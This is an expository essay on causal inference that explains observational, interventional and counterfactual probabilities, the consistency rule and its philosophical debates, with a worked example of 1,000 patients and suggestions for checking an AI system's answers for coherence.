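# Coherence between observational, interventional and counterfactual answers from one model

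## Three kinds of causal question and a single model that answers them

Causal questions come in three kinds: what tends to go with what, what an action would bring about, and what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. Over the past century, statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists have developed a theory in which the answer to each question is a probability, and the three kinds of probability constrain one another. An examiner can apply these constraints to any person or system that answers all three kinds of question, such as a doctor or a language model. The answers are coherent if a single account of how the world works could produce them all.

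Suppose some people with an illness take a medicine and others do not. "How often do people who take it recover?" is an observational question, which we can answer from medical records. "How many would recover if everyone took it?" is an interventional question. Records alone may give the wrong answer, because the people who now take the medicine may, for example, be sicker than the rest or have doctors who know what suits them. "This patient did not take it and did not recover. Would she have recovered if she had taken it?" is a counterfactual question, which starts from a known outcome and concerns what would have happened under the alternative.

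The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, arranges these questions in a hierarchy. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the same scheme, calls it a ladder of causation, with observational questions on rung 1 (seeing), interventional questions on rung 2 (doing) and counterfactual questions on rung 3 (imagining). Anyone who can answer the questions on one rung can also answer those below it. For example, the interventional question "What will happen if we double the price?" is the same as the counterfactual question "What would happen had the price been twice what it is?" Answers on a lower rung do not in general determine the answers above them.

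The difference between interventional and counterfactual questions is easy to overlook, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a borrowed example. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is as good as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, you would have won by calling tails, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

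Here x means taking the medicine and x' not taking it, while y means recovery and y' no recovery. P(y|x) is the observational probability of recovery among those who took the medicine. P(y_x) is the interventional probability of recovery if everyone took it. The subscript marks a condition that someone imposes, and many authors write P(y|do(x)) instead. P(y_x|x',y') is the counterfactual probability that someone who did not take the medicine and did not recover would have recovered if they had taken it.

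The subscript comes from the idea of a potential outcome. Y_x is the value that the outcome Y would take for a given patient if X, the taking of the medicine, were set to x. Every patient has two potential outcomes, Y_x and Y_x', and the choice of treatment only determines which one we observe. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, trace the model to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and the name to Donald Rubin. They concede that the model has odd features, chiefly that it treats both outcomes as settled before treatment, and that these features provoked vigorous attacks. They reply that the critics never produced a real example in which the model was misleading. They add that the outcomes need not be strictly determined, since one can give each patient a pair of probabilities instead. Some statisticians still prefer to avoid potential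 outcomes, and so have little use for rung 3. Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach, as Wang and colleagues describe it, refers only to what can be observed.

### The structural causal model

Potential outcomes need to come from somewhere. In the account that Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out, they come from a structural causal model. Such a model has background factors U, which it leaves unexplained, and an equation for each remaining variable that fixes its value from its causes. For the medicine two equations are enough:

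X = f_X(U)

Y = f_Y(X, U)

U stands for everything else relevant to the case, such as the patient's age, the severity of the illness, her genes and the distance to the pharmacy. Once U has a value, both equations have a definite solution. The only randomness in the model comes from the probability distribution over U.

One such model yields all three kinds of answer. An observational answer comes from leaving the equations unchanged, letting U vary according to its distribution, and finding how often Y is recovery among the cases where X = x. An interventional answer comes from replacing the equation for X with X = x and letting U vary over the whole population, while the equation for Y stays the same. Keeping that equation rests on the substantive assumption that the medicine acts on the body in the same way whether the patient chose it or somebody imposed it, which Wang and colleagues call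 autonomy.

The counterfactual answer takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Update on the facts. Discard every value of U that does not fit what happened to this patient, and rescale the probabilities of those that remain.
2. Change the condition. Replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. Predict. Solve for Y, using the updated distribution over U.

Without the first step, the procedure would return the interventional answer. An example from Pearl (2019), *Sufficient Causes*, shows how much the step matters. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and each is present independently with probability 1/2. Intervening to strike a match produces a fire half the time, because oxygen is present half the time. To find the probability that a match would have started a fire when there was no match and no fire, Pearl first updates on the absence of fire. This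 leaves three equally likely cases (oxygen alone, match alone, neither), only one of which contains oxygen, so Pearl arrives at 1/3.

That figure leaves out a fact given in the question, that nobody struck a match. Pearl's own definition conditions on this fact, which leaves only "oxygen alone" and "neither" and brings the answer back up to 1/2. In his other version of the example, where one coin decides both match and oxygen, the interventional and counterfactual answers differ even after this correction. The interventional answer is still 1/2, but the oxygen is missing whenever the match is, so the counterfactual answer is 0.

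### A thousand patients

A structural model with a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome is manageable even if the background factors U include thousands of things. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, point out that a two-valued outcome can depend on a two-valued treatment in only four ways, so each value of U corresponds to one of those four. In their example, Ann may attend a party, and Bob either comes regardless, comes only if she does, comes only if she does not, or stays at home regardless.

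Patients fall into four response types: those who always recover, those who are helped (they recover only with the medicine), those who are hurt (they recover only without it), and those who never recover. Epidemiologists have long used this classification, which *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* credits to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. The outcome in that paper is a disease, so the types have names such as "doomed" and "immune".

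So the whole model for the medicine fits in a table that sorts people by whether they took it and how they would respond. Here is an invented population of 1,000.

| Response type | With the medicine | Without it | Takers | Non-takers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Helped | recovers | does not | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Hurt | does not | recovers | 40 | 120 | 160 |
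| Never recovers | does not | does not | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Total | | | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The observational answers come first. There are 400 takers, so P(x) = 0.40. The takers who recover are those who always recover and those whom the medicine helps, 80 + 160 = 240, which gives P(y|x) = 240/400 = 0.60. The non-takers who recover are those who always recover and those whom the medicine would have hurt, 180 + 120 = 300, so P(y|x') = 300/600 = 0.50. (Both counts assume that a patient's actual outcome is the potential outcome for what she actually did, which is the consistency rule.) Altogether 540 people recover, and P(y) = 0.54. Somebody who had only the medical records would see four groups and nothing of the response types:

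| | Recovered (y) | Did not recover (y') |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine (x) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Did not take it (x') | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The interventional answers don't depend on who actually took the medicine. If everyone took it, the 260 who always recover and the 220 whom it helps would recover, so P(y_x) = 0.48. If nobody took it, the 260 would recover along with the 160 whom it would have hurt, so P(y_x') = 0.42.

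Both figures are well below the observed rates of 0.60 and 0.50 because of who takes the medicine. It helps 40% of the takers and would help only 10% of the non-takers, as though many patients or their doctors could partly predict who would benefit. Epidemiologists call this kind of mismatch between the groups confounding, and it can be missed. In *Exchangeability of Measures of Association Before and After Exposure Status Is Flipped*, Suzuki, Yamamoto and Yamamoto (2023) build a similar table of 1,000 people in which the observed risks are 0.60 with exposure and 0.40 without, while the interventional risks are 0.56 and 0.36. The difference is 0.20 in both cases, so a researcher who compared only the differences would see no sign of confounding, even though both observed risks are 0.04 too high.

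The counterfactual question is whether a patient who did not take the medicine and did not recover would have recovered with it. Updating on these facts leaves 300 people, the 60 non-takers of the helped type and the 240 who never recover. If all 300 took the medicine, the 60 would recover, so P(y_x|x',y') = 60/300 = 0.20. Skipping the update would give 0.48 instead.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the upper two rungs by the distributions they require. An interventional answer needs only the distribution of one potential outcome at a time, while a counterfactual answer generally needs the joint distribution of both. In the table, P(y_x) depends only on the sum of the "always" and "helped" rows, and P(y_x') only on the sum of the "always" and "hurt" rows. The share of people the medicine helps is the "helped" row by itself, 0.22.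 The share it hurts is 0.16, and the difference of 0.06 equals the difference between P(y_x) = 0.48 and P(y_x') = 0.42. A perfect randomised trial would find this difference, but its results alone could not distinguish this medicine from one that helps 6% of people and hurts nobody.

Some quantities can be classed as either interventional or counterfactual. One is the recovery rate that people who took the medicine would have had without it, P(y_x'|x), which is (80 + 40)/400 = 0.30. It is counterfactual in Pearl's notation because it combines an imposed condition with a contrary fact. Wu and Wang class it as interventional because it involves only one potential outcome. They state that this is a convention and implies no disagreement about what data can show.

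### What coherence means

A set of answers is coherent if at least one table of this kind implies all of them. The table's eight cells (two things a person can do, four response types) must hold shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that for these questions any causal model of a two-valued cause and outcome, however complicated, can be reduced to eight such shares. The person or program giving the answers need not have a table in mind.

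Suppose a system estimates that 48% of patients would recover if everyone took the medicine and 42% if nobody did, but also estimates that the medicine makes no difference to any individual patient. Each answer is believable alone, but no table fits all three. If the medicine makes no difference to anyone, the "helped" and "hurt" rows are empty, and the two percentages must be equal.

Coherence is weaker than accuracy. A system that placed all 1,000 people in the "never recovers" row would give coherent answers, but they would describe a medicine and an illness that do not exist. The true answers all come from one population, so a fully accurate set is coherent. An incoherent set must therefore contain at least one error, although the incoherence alone does not show which answer is wrong.

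A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out that way. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, stress that calibration is an average over many cases and does not prevent a system from giving 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation in the same case. For example, a system could give each of the 1,000 patients a 0.54 probability of recovering but, when asked about failing to recover, answer 0.40 for takers and 0.50 for non-takers. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities add up to 0.94 for every taker and 1.04 for every non-taker.

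Coherence is also different from giving a steady answer when a question is reworded. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asks language models related questions in three wordings to separate two faults. If the mismatch between a model's answers scatters around zero as the wording changes, the model is unstable, and averaging several replies would help. If the mismatch stays the same under every wording, the model's judgments really conflict, and asking again won't help.

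A language model can also give the same answer every time when the data don't favour that answer over others. *WorldKernel* (2026) describes a randomised population in which an outcome has probability 0.7 with a treatment and 0.5 without it. Claude, Anthropic's language model, received the full observational and interventional tables and had to judge how likely it was that a treated person who had the outcome would not have had it untreated. It answered 0.40 on all five calls. One causal model that fits the tables gives 0.286, and another, in which the two potential outcomes are independent, gives 0.500. The paper attributes the 0.40 to an assumption of independence, which cannot be right because independence gives 0.500. The 0.40 is coherent, since a population in which the treatment produces the outcome in 28% of people and prevents it in 8% would yield it exactly, but nothing in the tables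 favours it over 0.286 or 0.500.

Coherence matters more for counterfactual answers than for the others because no experiment could have settled which of the three numbers was right. Researchers can check an observational answer against records and an interventional one with a randomised trial. To check a counterfactual answer directly, they would have to see the same patient on the same occasion both with and without the medicine. Wang and colleagues call this obstacle by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Treating her in March and leaving her untreated in April does not solve the problem, because by April she is a different case. An examiner who invents the population, as here, can read the right answer off the table. No such table exists for real patients, so researchers can only ask which answers could be true together.

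## The consistency rule

A patient took the medicine and recovered. Would she have recovered if she had taken the medicine? It sounds like a trick question, because she did take it and we know how things turned out. The answer is yes, and the consistency rule is the general form of that answer:

If X = x, then Y_x = Y.

When the antecedent (the "if X had been x" part) is already true, the counterfactual outcome equals the actual one. For a patient who took the medicine, the rule therefore gives Y_x, her outcome with the medicine, but not Y_x', her outcome without it.

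The consistency rule connects potential outcomes to data. Without it, a researcher could assign any value of Y_x to the 240 takers who recovered without contradicting any medical record. The rule holds for both the 160 takers whom the medicine helped and the 80 who would have recovered anyway, so it doesn't imply that the medicine worked.

### Deriving the rule from the equations

The consistency rule follows from the definition of a structural causal model, so we don't have to assume it. In the medicine example, the two equations are X = f_X(U) and Y = f_Y(X, U), and we consider a patient whose background factors have the value u.

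1. She took the medicine, so f_X(u) = x.
2. Her actual outcome comes from putting that x into the second equation, so Y = f_Y(x, u).
3. To find Y_x, replace the first equation with X = x. The second equation and the value u stay as they were, so Y_x = f_Y(x, u).
4. Steps 2 and 3 end in the same expression, so Y_x = Y.

The argument also works for a model with hundreds of variables. The patient's actual values solve all the equations. If we replace the equation for X with X = x, they still do, because X was already x and no other equation has changed. If the new equations have only one solution, it must be her actual values, so her outcome and every other variable in the model stay the same. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states consistency in this broad form, in which setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable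 unchanged.

The derivation requires that the equations have a single solution, and that imposing x replaces one equation and changes nothing else. The first condition fails if, for example, Ann goes to a party exactly when Bob does, and Bob goes exactly when Ann does. The equations then allow both to go or both to stay at home. Even if both in fact went, and somebody imposes the same weather they had anyway, the equations don't determine whether they go. Most of the dispute about the rule is about the second condition.

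### Composition

The rule is a special case of a principle called composition, which David Galles and Judea Pearl included in a 1998 set of axioms for counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, restate it. With the letters used for the medicine, it is:

If X_w = x and Y_w = y, then Y_wx = y.

Here w is a condition that someone has already imposed, such as the patient's enrolment in a clinic's programme. Suppose that enrolling her would lead her to take the medicine and recover. Then enrolling her and also making her take the medicine would lead to recovery too, because she would have taken it anyway.

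If there is no prior intervention, w is empty, so X_w is X, Y_w is Y, and Y_wx is Y_x. Composition then becomes "if X = x and Y = y, then Y_x = y", which is the consistency rule. Conversely, a model in which w has already been imposed is itself a structural model, so applying the four steps to it gives composition.

Anyone who starts from potential outcomes without underlying equations has to assume composition separately. In an example from Ibeling and Icard that omits it, a random draw assigns people to a treatment or to none, everyone complies, and the draw has no effect on the outcome once the treatment is fixed. The average effect measured in the trial is 1/2. Yet the average effect of the treatment could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4, because these assumptions don't equate a person's outcome if she takes the treatment with her outcome if she takes it and the draw assigned her to it. Composition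 adds this equality, which makes the treatment effect 1/2 as well. Economists and statisticians who use this kind of trial had built the equality into their notation.

### David Lewis's version

The philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals implies the same rule without using equations. In his theory, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. Lewis assumes that no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself, a condition known as centering. So if A is true, the most similar world where A holds is our own, and the sentence is true exactly when C is. Taking A to be "X = x" and C to be "Y = y" gives the consistency rule.

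Centering makes some odd sentences true. If it is raining in Lima and you are reading, then "if it were raining in Lima, you would be reading" is true, even though the rain has no effect on your reading. Some philosophers count this against Lewis. It isn't a problem for the consistency rule, because Y_x = Y doesn't mean that x caused Y. To learn whether the medicine made a difference, one also needs Y_x'.

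Lewis also considers a weaker condition, under which other worlds may tie with ours, being as similar to it as it is to itself. Then A and C can both be true while "if A were so, C would be so" is false, because A holds without C in one of the tied worlds. But if A and this conditional are both true, C must still be true. That is enough for the consistency rule as long as Y_x has exactly one value. Suppose the patient took the medicine and Y_x is recovery. By the weaker condition she recovered, so Y is recovery too. Anyone who denies the rule because of such ties must therefore deny that "her outcome if she had taken the medicine" has a single definite value.

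### Assumption or theorem?

In epidemiology, Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis, and separately Tyler VanderWeele, treated consistency in 2009 as an assumption that could be false. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) illustrates the problem with a hospital that has three surgeons, where a patient might do well with one and badly with another. "Her outcome if she had surgery" then has no single value that the rule could equate with what actually happened.

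VanderWeele and Hernán write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a in version k, so Y(surgery, 2) is the outcome if the second surgeon operates. This notation separates two ideas that epidemiologists often conflate. Treatment-variation irrelevance means that a patient's outcome is the same under every version of a treatment. Consistency means that her actual outcome equals the potential outcome for the treatment she actually received. If her outcome depends on the surgeon, irrelevance fails, but a more detailed form of consistency still holds, in which Y = Y(surgery, k) if surgeon k operated on her. Versions can also matter for one outcome and not another. For example, the choice of surgeon might affect survival but not the length of the hospital stay.

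Naming the surgeon is not always possible or useful. The hospital may have no record of who operated. A patient deciding whether to have surgery may be unable to choose her surgeon, and a health service comparing surgery with radiation cannot have its best surgeon do every operation. VanderWeele and Hernán therefore offer another definition, in which "her outcome if she had surgery" means her outcome with whichever surgeon she would have been given. For a patient who did have surgery, that is the surgeon she had, so the original rule holds again even if nobody knows who the surgeon was.

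Pearl (2010), in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, replied that the rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no alteration, even when versions of a treatment have side effects. He argued that warnings about side effects belong in the causal model, where everyone can see them. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, adds that the rule appears to fail only when people confuse the antecedent with the means of making it true. In a drug trial, for example, the antecedent might be "she took the medicine", and the means include nurses, appointments and consent forms, any of which may have effects of their own.

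Ibeling and Icard assume neither framework, and their analysis shows how an apparent violation arises. Suppose there are three possible doses: none, single and double. A patient took a single dose and recovered, but a double dose would have made her worse and prevented her recovery. These facts do not conflict. Now suppose someone merges the single and double doses into "took the medicine" and uses the double dose to evaluate the counterfactual. Under the merged description, she took the medicine and recovered, but if she had taken the medicine, she would not have recovered. That violates both the consistency rule and composition. The merger would have caused no violation if her outcome had been the same at both doses, which is treatment-variation irrelevance again.

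They also prove that every set of potential outcomes, including sets that break composition, is a simplified description of some more detailed set that a structural model could produce. So one can always explain a violation by supposing that the variables leave out a relevant detail.

Consistency is a theorem if one starts with structural equations, but an assumption if one starts with potential outcomes. It can even serve as something close to a definition. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describe the standard approach as using consistency to construct the observed variables from the potential ones.

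Pearl seems right about the logic, but calling the rule a theorem does not make any particular study more reliable. The theorem is about Y_x as the model defines it, and whether a trial or a hospital's records measure that Y_x is still a factual question. An epidemiologist who leaves the surgeons out of the equations can derive the rule correctly and still predict the wrong number of deaths. The risk that worried Cole, Frangakis and VanderWeele remains, but it now lies in how the treatment is described rather than in the rule.

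### A pill taken by choice and a pill given in a trial

Pearl's 2018 paper says that, under the rule, a patient who happened to take a treatment and recovered would also have recovered had he taken it by choice, by persuasion or under an ideal experimental protocol. The derivation supports this only if choice and persuasion affect recovery solely through the treatment, which often may not be the case. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Mothers who choose to start may continue for longer than mothers assigned to start, so their babies' weights at three months may differ.

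The remedy is to add a variable M for how the patient came by the pill:

Y = f_Y(X, M, U)

If she chose the pill and recovered, setting X = x leaves M at "choice". Her outcome is then f_Y(x, choice, u), which is her actual outcome, so the rule holds. A trial sets both X, the pill, and M, the way she gets it, so her outcome would be f_Y(x, trial, u). The rule does not imply that this equals her actual outcome. Composition does not imply this either, because it lets us set an extra variable without changing the outcome only if that variable would have had the same value anyway, and M would have been "choice".

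The difference can change the figures. Suppose the medicine helps 160 of the people who take it, but 20 of them recover only because they take the pill at bedtime. If nurses in a trial give the pill to all 1,000 people in the morning, and the timing matters to nobody else, 460 people will recover instead of the 480 in the table. Recovery rates of 0.46 and 0.48 may both be right, since the first is for pills taken in the morning and the second is for pills taken when people choose.

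Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, use a golf example to show how a hidden version of a treatment can bias a causal estimate. In their invented data, 10% of golfers who use a putter for their second shot on a short hole finish in two strokes or fewer, against 1% of those who use an iron. To assess whether putting causes low scores, they calculate, on some assumptions about how much golfers vary, that differences between players cannot account for the whole gap, and that a difference of at least 0.05 remains. But golfers putt when the ball is already on the green. Knaeble and colleagues treat the position of the ball as a hidden version of "putting", and judge that it could plausibly produce a bias of 0.05 or more, which would be enough to account for that minimum difference.

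They then split the bias into two parts. The first compares golfers who choose to putt with the same golfers made to putt when they would have putted anyway. They estimate that this part is close to zero for golf, as one would expect from the consistency rule. The second part comes from making golfers use a club they would not have chosen, such as a putter in long grass, and it is large. So "consistency" in their paper is a stronger condition than the rule for single cases, and it can fail where the rule holds. In Pearl's approach, one would add the position of the ball to the model as a cause of both the choice of club and the score.

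### "Had she weighed 70 kilos"

Body weight is harder, because nobody can impose a weight directly. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that studies of obesity and death violate consistency for this reason. Exercise and liposuction might bring the same woman to the same weight but leave her with different chances of dying. Researchers do not know how each person in a study came to have a body mass index (weight relative to height) of 20. Hernán and Taubman therefore call the outcome under assignment to that index "too vague a concept", in a passage quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. That article objects that their standard would stop epidemiologists from counting obesity or high blood pressure as causes and leave them only interventions to study.

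Pearl answers that "had she weighed 70 kilos" refers to the smallest change that would make her weigh 70 kilos, not to any diet or operation, so that nothing else changes except what her weight affects. He compares this with tyre pressure, which one can change only through the volume, temperature or amount of gas, yet people talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

The comparison works because the bumpiness of the ride depends on the pressure and hardly at all on how the pressure came about. Weight is less clearly like this, since a woman of 70 kilos may carry a lot of fat or a lot of muscle. Pearl accepts that body mass index is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which a longer list of bodily factors would describe better. But then "she weighs 70 kilos" amounts to "she has this list of factors, or that one, or another". Pearl holds that antecedents containing "or",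 such as "paint the wall red or blue", give a range of answers unless one adds further assumptions. So Pearl and Hernán are closer on the question as ordinary people would ask it than the tone of their exchange suggests. They still disagree about whether the full list of factors has effects worth estimating when no one knows how to impose it.

Experiments can sometimes show how much the vagueness matters. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to several weight-loss methods that work through different mechanisms. If all the methods improved health by similar amounts, it would be reasonable to attribute the improvement to the weight loss itself.

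This vagueness affects a woman who weighs 90 kilos much more than one who weighs 70. For the woman who already weighs 70 kilos, no change is needed to make the antecedent true, so the answer is her actual outcome. The rule can seem to fail for her only if the person asking has in mind a different way of reaching 70 kilos.

### When an AI breaks the rule

In the simplest case, an examiner tells an AI system that Maria took the medicine and recovered, then asks how likely it is that she would have recovered if she had taken it. The coherent answer is 1, because the question already states that she took it and recovered. If the AI answers 0.48, it has probably ignored what it was told about Maria, since 0.48 is the proportion of the population of 1,000 who would recover if everyone took the medicine.

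Suppose instead that the AI answers 0.9, because she might have taken the pill at a different time or in a different dose and not recovered. It has then interpreted "she took the medicine" as referring to one particular pill, and "if she had taken the medicine" as covering several ways of taking it. Both readings are defensible, but they describe different conditions, and the consistency rule applies only if the condition is the same in both places.

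The examiner can tell which fault is present by asking again about the same pill, taken at the same dose and hour and for the same reasons. If the answer rises to 1, the first answer was lower because the question was vague. If it stays at 0.9, the AI is contradicting itself, unless its answer assumes that recovery is partly a matter of chance and that even an identical pill might not have worked.

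The AI's own explanation is weaker evidence than the second answer. By Ibeling and Icard's theorem, some missing detail could account for any violation, so an AI that is allowed to invent the detail afterwards can never fail the test. The examiner should check the AI's other answers against the detail it has supplied. If the AI defends its 0.9 by saying that patients like Maria might not recover on a double dose, it should not also predict that all such patients would recover if everyone took a double dose.

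## Counterfactual probabilities when the antecedent is true

The consistency rule concerns one case at a time, but it carries over to probabilities in a single step. Among cases where X = x, "Y_x = y" and "Y = y" describe the same event, so they have the same probability whatever else we know:

P(Y_x = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z).

Z stands for any further facts, such as a patient's age, how ill she was, or whether she went back to work the following week. The equation requires only that X = x and Z = z have a nonzero probability of occurring together, since otherwise neither side is defined. If Z includes the outcome, both sides are 1 or both are 0. Tian and Pearl use the same step to simplify their formulas, writing y in place of y_x wherever x is among the facts.

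The left side is a counterfactual probability and the right side is an observational one, so medical records can answer this kind of counterfactual question. In the population of 1,000, 240 of the 400 takers recovered, so the proportion of takers who would have recovered if they had taken the medicine is 0.60. The interventional answer, 0.48, is wrong here because it also covers the 600 non-takers, only 40% of whom would recover with the medicine. Confounding doesn't affect the equation because it is only about people who took the medicine.

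### Pairs of questions

An examiner can check an AI against the equation by asking it two questions, one about a plain frequency and one about a counterfactual whose antecedent is true.

| Observational question | Counterfactual question | Answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who took the medicine, what share recovered? | Of those who took it, what share would have recovered if they had taken it? | 0.60 |
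| Of those who did not take it, what share recovered? | Of those who did not take it, what share would have recovered if they had not taken it? | 0.50 |
| Of the takers over 70, what share recovered? | Of the takers over 70, what share would have recovered if they had taken it? | Any figure, but the same one twice |

The examiner doesn't need to know the true rates, because the check is only whether the two answers match. An AI that answers 0.60 and then 0.48 fails. The 0.48 suggests that it has switched from the takers to the whole population, for which 0.48 is the right answer. A second answer of 0.40 would suggest that it has answered about the non-takers.

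The question "What share would recover if everyone took it?" doesn't belong in the table, because its answer equals 0.60 only if the non-takers would recover at the same rate on the medicine as the takers did. An examiner who required 0.60 here would penalise the AI for accounting for the confounding.

### "If they had taken it"

An AI could answer 0.40 because "if they had taken it" usually suggests that they did not. Someone who reads this phrase in a question about takers may decide that the question contains a mistake and was meant to be about the other group.

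But the suggestion isn't part of what the sentence means. The logician Alan Anderson gave the standard example in 1951. A doctor says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he does show. The doctor offers this as evidence that Jones took arsenic, which would make no sense if the sentence implied that he hadn't. If a blood test then finds arsenic, the doctor's remark doesn't become false.

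Anderson's doctor, though, does not yet know whether Jones took arsenic. Once everybody knows that he did, "if he had taken arsenic" sounds odd. The examiner's questions sound odd for the same reason, because they state the antecedent as a fact and then ask the AI to suppose it. A clearer question begins with the whole population: "For each of these 1,000 patients, consider whether he or she would recover with the medicine. For how many of the 400 who in fact took it is the answer yes?" If the AI answers 240 to this question, which is 0.60 of the 400, but 0.40 to the shorter one, it has probably misread the shorter one.

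### Morgenbesser's coin

Chance can also make a sensible answerer seem to fail. If an AI is told that a patient took the medicine and recovered, it may consider a rerun of her case in which chance events could turn out differently, and conclude that she might not have recovered. Philosophers have long argued over whether a counterfactual holds the actual chance outcomes fixed, and they usually discuss an example from Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone tosses a coin, and nothing determines in advance how it will land. You decline a bet on heads while the coin is in the air, and it lands heads. The question is whether you would have won if you had accepted the bet.

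Most people say yes. Loewenstein calls this the consensus in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, but questions it. Michael Slote, who reported the example in 1978, rejected that answer. He replied that if he had bet on heads, the coin might have come up tails (quoted in Goodsell 2021, *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*). Goodsell argues that people reason badly when they infer, from the bet's lack of causal influence on the coin, that the coin would have landed the same way.

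A causal model yields the same inference by construction. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* uses one equation, W = B × H, where B is 1 if you bet on heads, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if you win. In the actual case, B = 0 and H = 1. Setting B to 1 doesn't change H, because the model has no arrow from the bet to the coin, so W = 1 and you would have won. If the person tossing the coin had been waiting for your decision, the bet would affect the toss and H would need its own equation. You could then no longer conclude from the heads you saw that you would have won.

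Philosophers who want to define causation in terms of counterfactuals can't give this answer as easily. Lewis's theory evaluates counterfactuals at the worlds most similar to ours, and Schwarz notes that many people consider the coin a problem for it. Loewenstein describes a common belief that any theory that implies you would have won must appeal to causal independence. A theory that does so can't use counterfactuals to explain what causation is. Structural models avoid this problem because they take causal relations as given.

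The coin case also shows how counterfactuals differ from forecasts. While the coin was in the air, you had no grounds for saying "if I bet on heads, I will win". Phillips, in *Morgenbesser Cases*, explains that this led Jonathan Bennett to give up the principle that every correct "would have" matches a "will" that was correct at some earlier time. Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, says that such cases appear to refute the suppositional theory of counterfactuals, which ties confidence in a "would have" to earlier confidence in the corresponding "will". Pearl's three-step procedure matches the common judgment because its first step updates on everything that happened, including how the coin fell.

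The consistency rule doesn't apply to Morgenbesser's example, because you declined the bet and the antecedent is therefore false. The example still seems to support the rule, since if the coin would have landed the same way had you taken the bet, it ought to land the same way when nothing is changed. Some people nevertheless accept the first claim and deny the second.

### When recovery is itself a matter of chance

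In a deterministic model, the background factors U include luck, so holding U fixed also holds luck fixed. If recovery is irreducibly random, no value of U determines it. The derivation of the consistency rule then fails, because f_Y(x, u) no longer has a single value. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn go further and object to treating potential outcomes as real. In a passage that *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) quotes, they argue that doing so makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fix the entire future.

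This kind of randomness need not come from quantum physics. Language models, for example, usually generate text partly at random. The computer produces the random numbers by a fixed procedure, but Beckers (2025) observes in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that people usually ignore this as an implementation detail. As we normally describe a language model, its replies depend on chance.

Beckers wants to keep counterfactuals without assuming determinism. His models replace each equation with a rule that may allow several values. Take a patient whose illness is certain to kill her without treatment and who may or may not recover with it. The rule for her outcome gives death if she goes untreated, and either recovery or death if she is treated. A counterfactual then takes three steps:

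1. For each variable, look at the values that its causes actually had. For those values only, replace the list of possible results with the result that occurred.
2. Impose the condition.
3. Work out every outcome that is still possible. She "would" have recovered if all of them include recovery, and "might" have if at least one does.

Suppose she was treated and recovered. The first step reduces the list for "treated" to recovery, so imposing treatment gives recovery, as the consistency rule requires. Beckers proves that the rule holds in all his models. Suppose instead that she went untreated and died. The list for "treated" still has both entries, so she might or might not have recovered with treatment. In a deterministic model, one of these outcomes would be certain, even if nobody could find out which. Morgenbesser's coin would still have landed heads in Beckers's models if you had bet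 differently, because its causes are the same whether or not you bet.

Both of Beckers's papers also give these models probabilities. The result that occurred gets probability 1 given the causes that actually operated, while the chances under any other causes stay as they were. Beckers discusses a Russian roulette example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a player chooses between a gun with six chambers and one with seven, then spins the cylinder and fires. Each gun holds one bullet. If the player picks the six-chambered gun and survives, then on Beckers's account the probability that he would have survived is 1 if he had picked that gun and 6/7 if he had picked the other, since surviving with one gun gives no information about the other. This result requires a model that includes every relevant cause. For example, if a friend might have secretly unloaded both guns, surviving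 with one would be evidence that both were unloaded.

### A theory that draws again

*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2023) uses similar rules but reaches the opposite result. Imposing a condition holds fixed only what the condition doesn't causally influence, so everything downstream of it could turn out differently. Suppose Alice tossed a coin and it landed heads. On Barbero's account, "if Alice had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is false, because tails is possible again.

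Yet Barbero's account agrees with the common verdict on Morgenbesser's coin, that you would have won if you had bet on the side that came up, because the toss is not downstream of your bet. He makes the same point with an example in which Alice jumps on one planet while Bob tosses a coin on another. Making Alice jump should not undo Bob's result. Bennett also held that you would have won the bet, but he denied that an indeterministic coin he tossed, which landed heads, would have landed heads if he had tossed it. So agreement about Morgenbesser's coin doesn't settle whether the reduction to observed frequencies holds.

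One of Barbero's two reasons for drawing again is that imposing a condition never really returns us to the actual world, because an outside intervention now determines Alice's toss instead of its natural causes. But this is equally true in a deterministic model, where his own definition leaves the outcome unchanged. The intervention therefore can't explain the difference by itself. One would also have to hold that any toss produced in a new way counts as a new trial.

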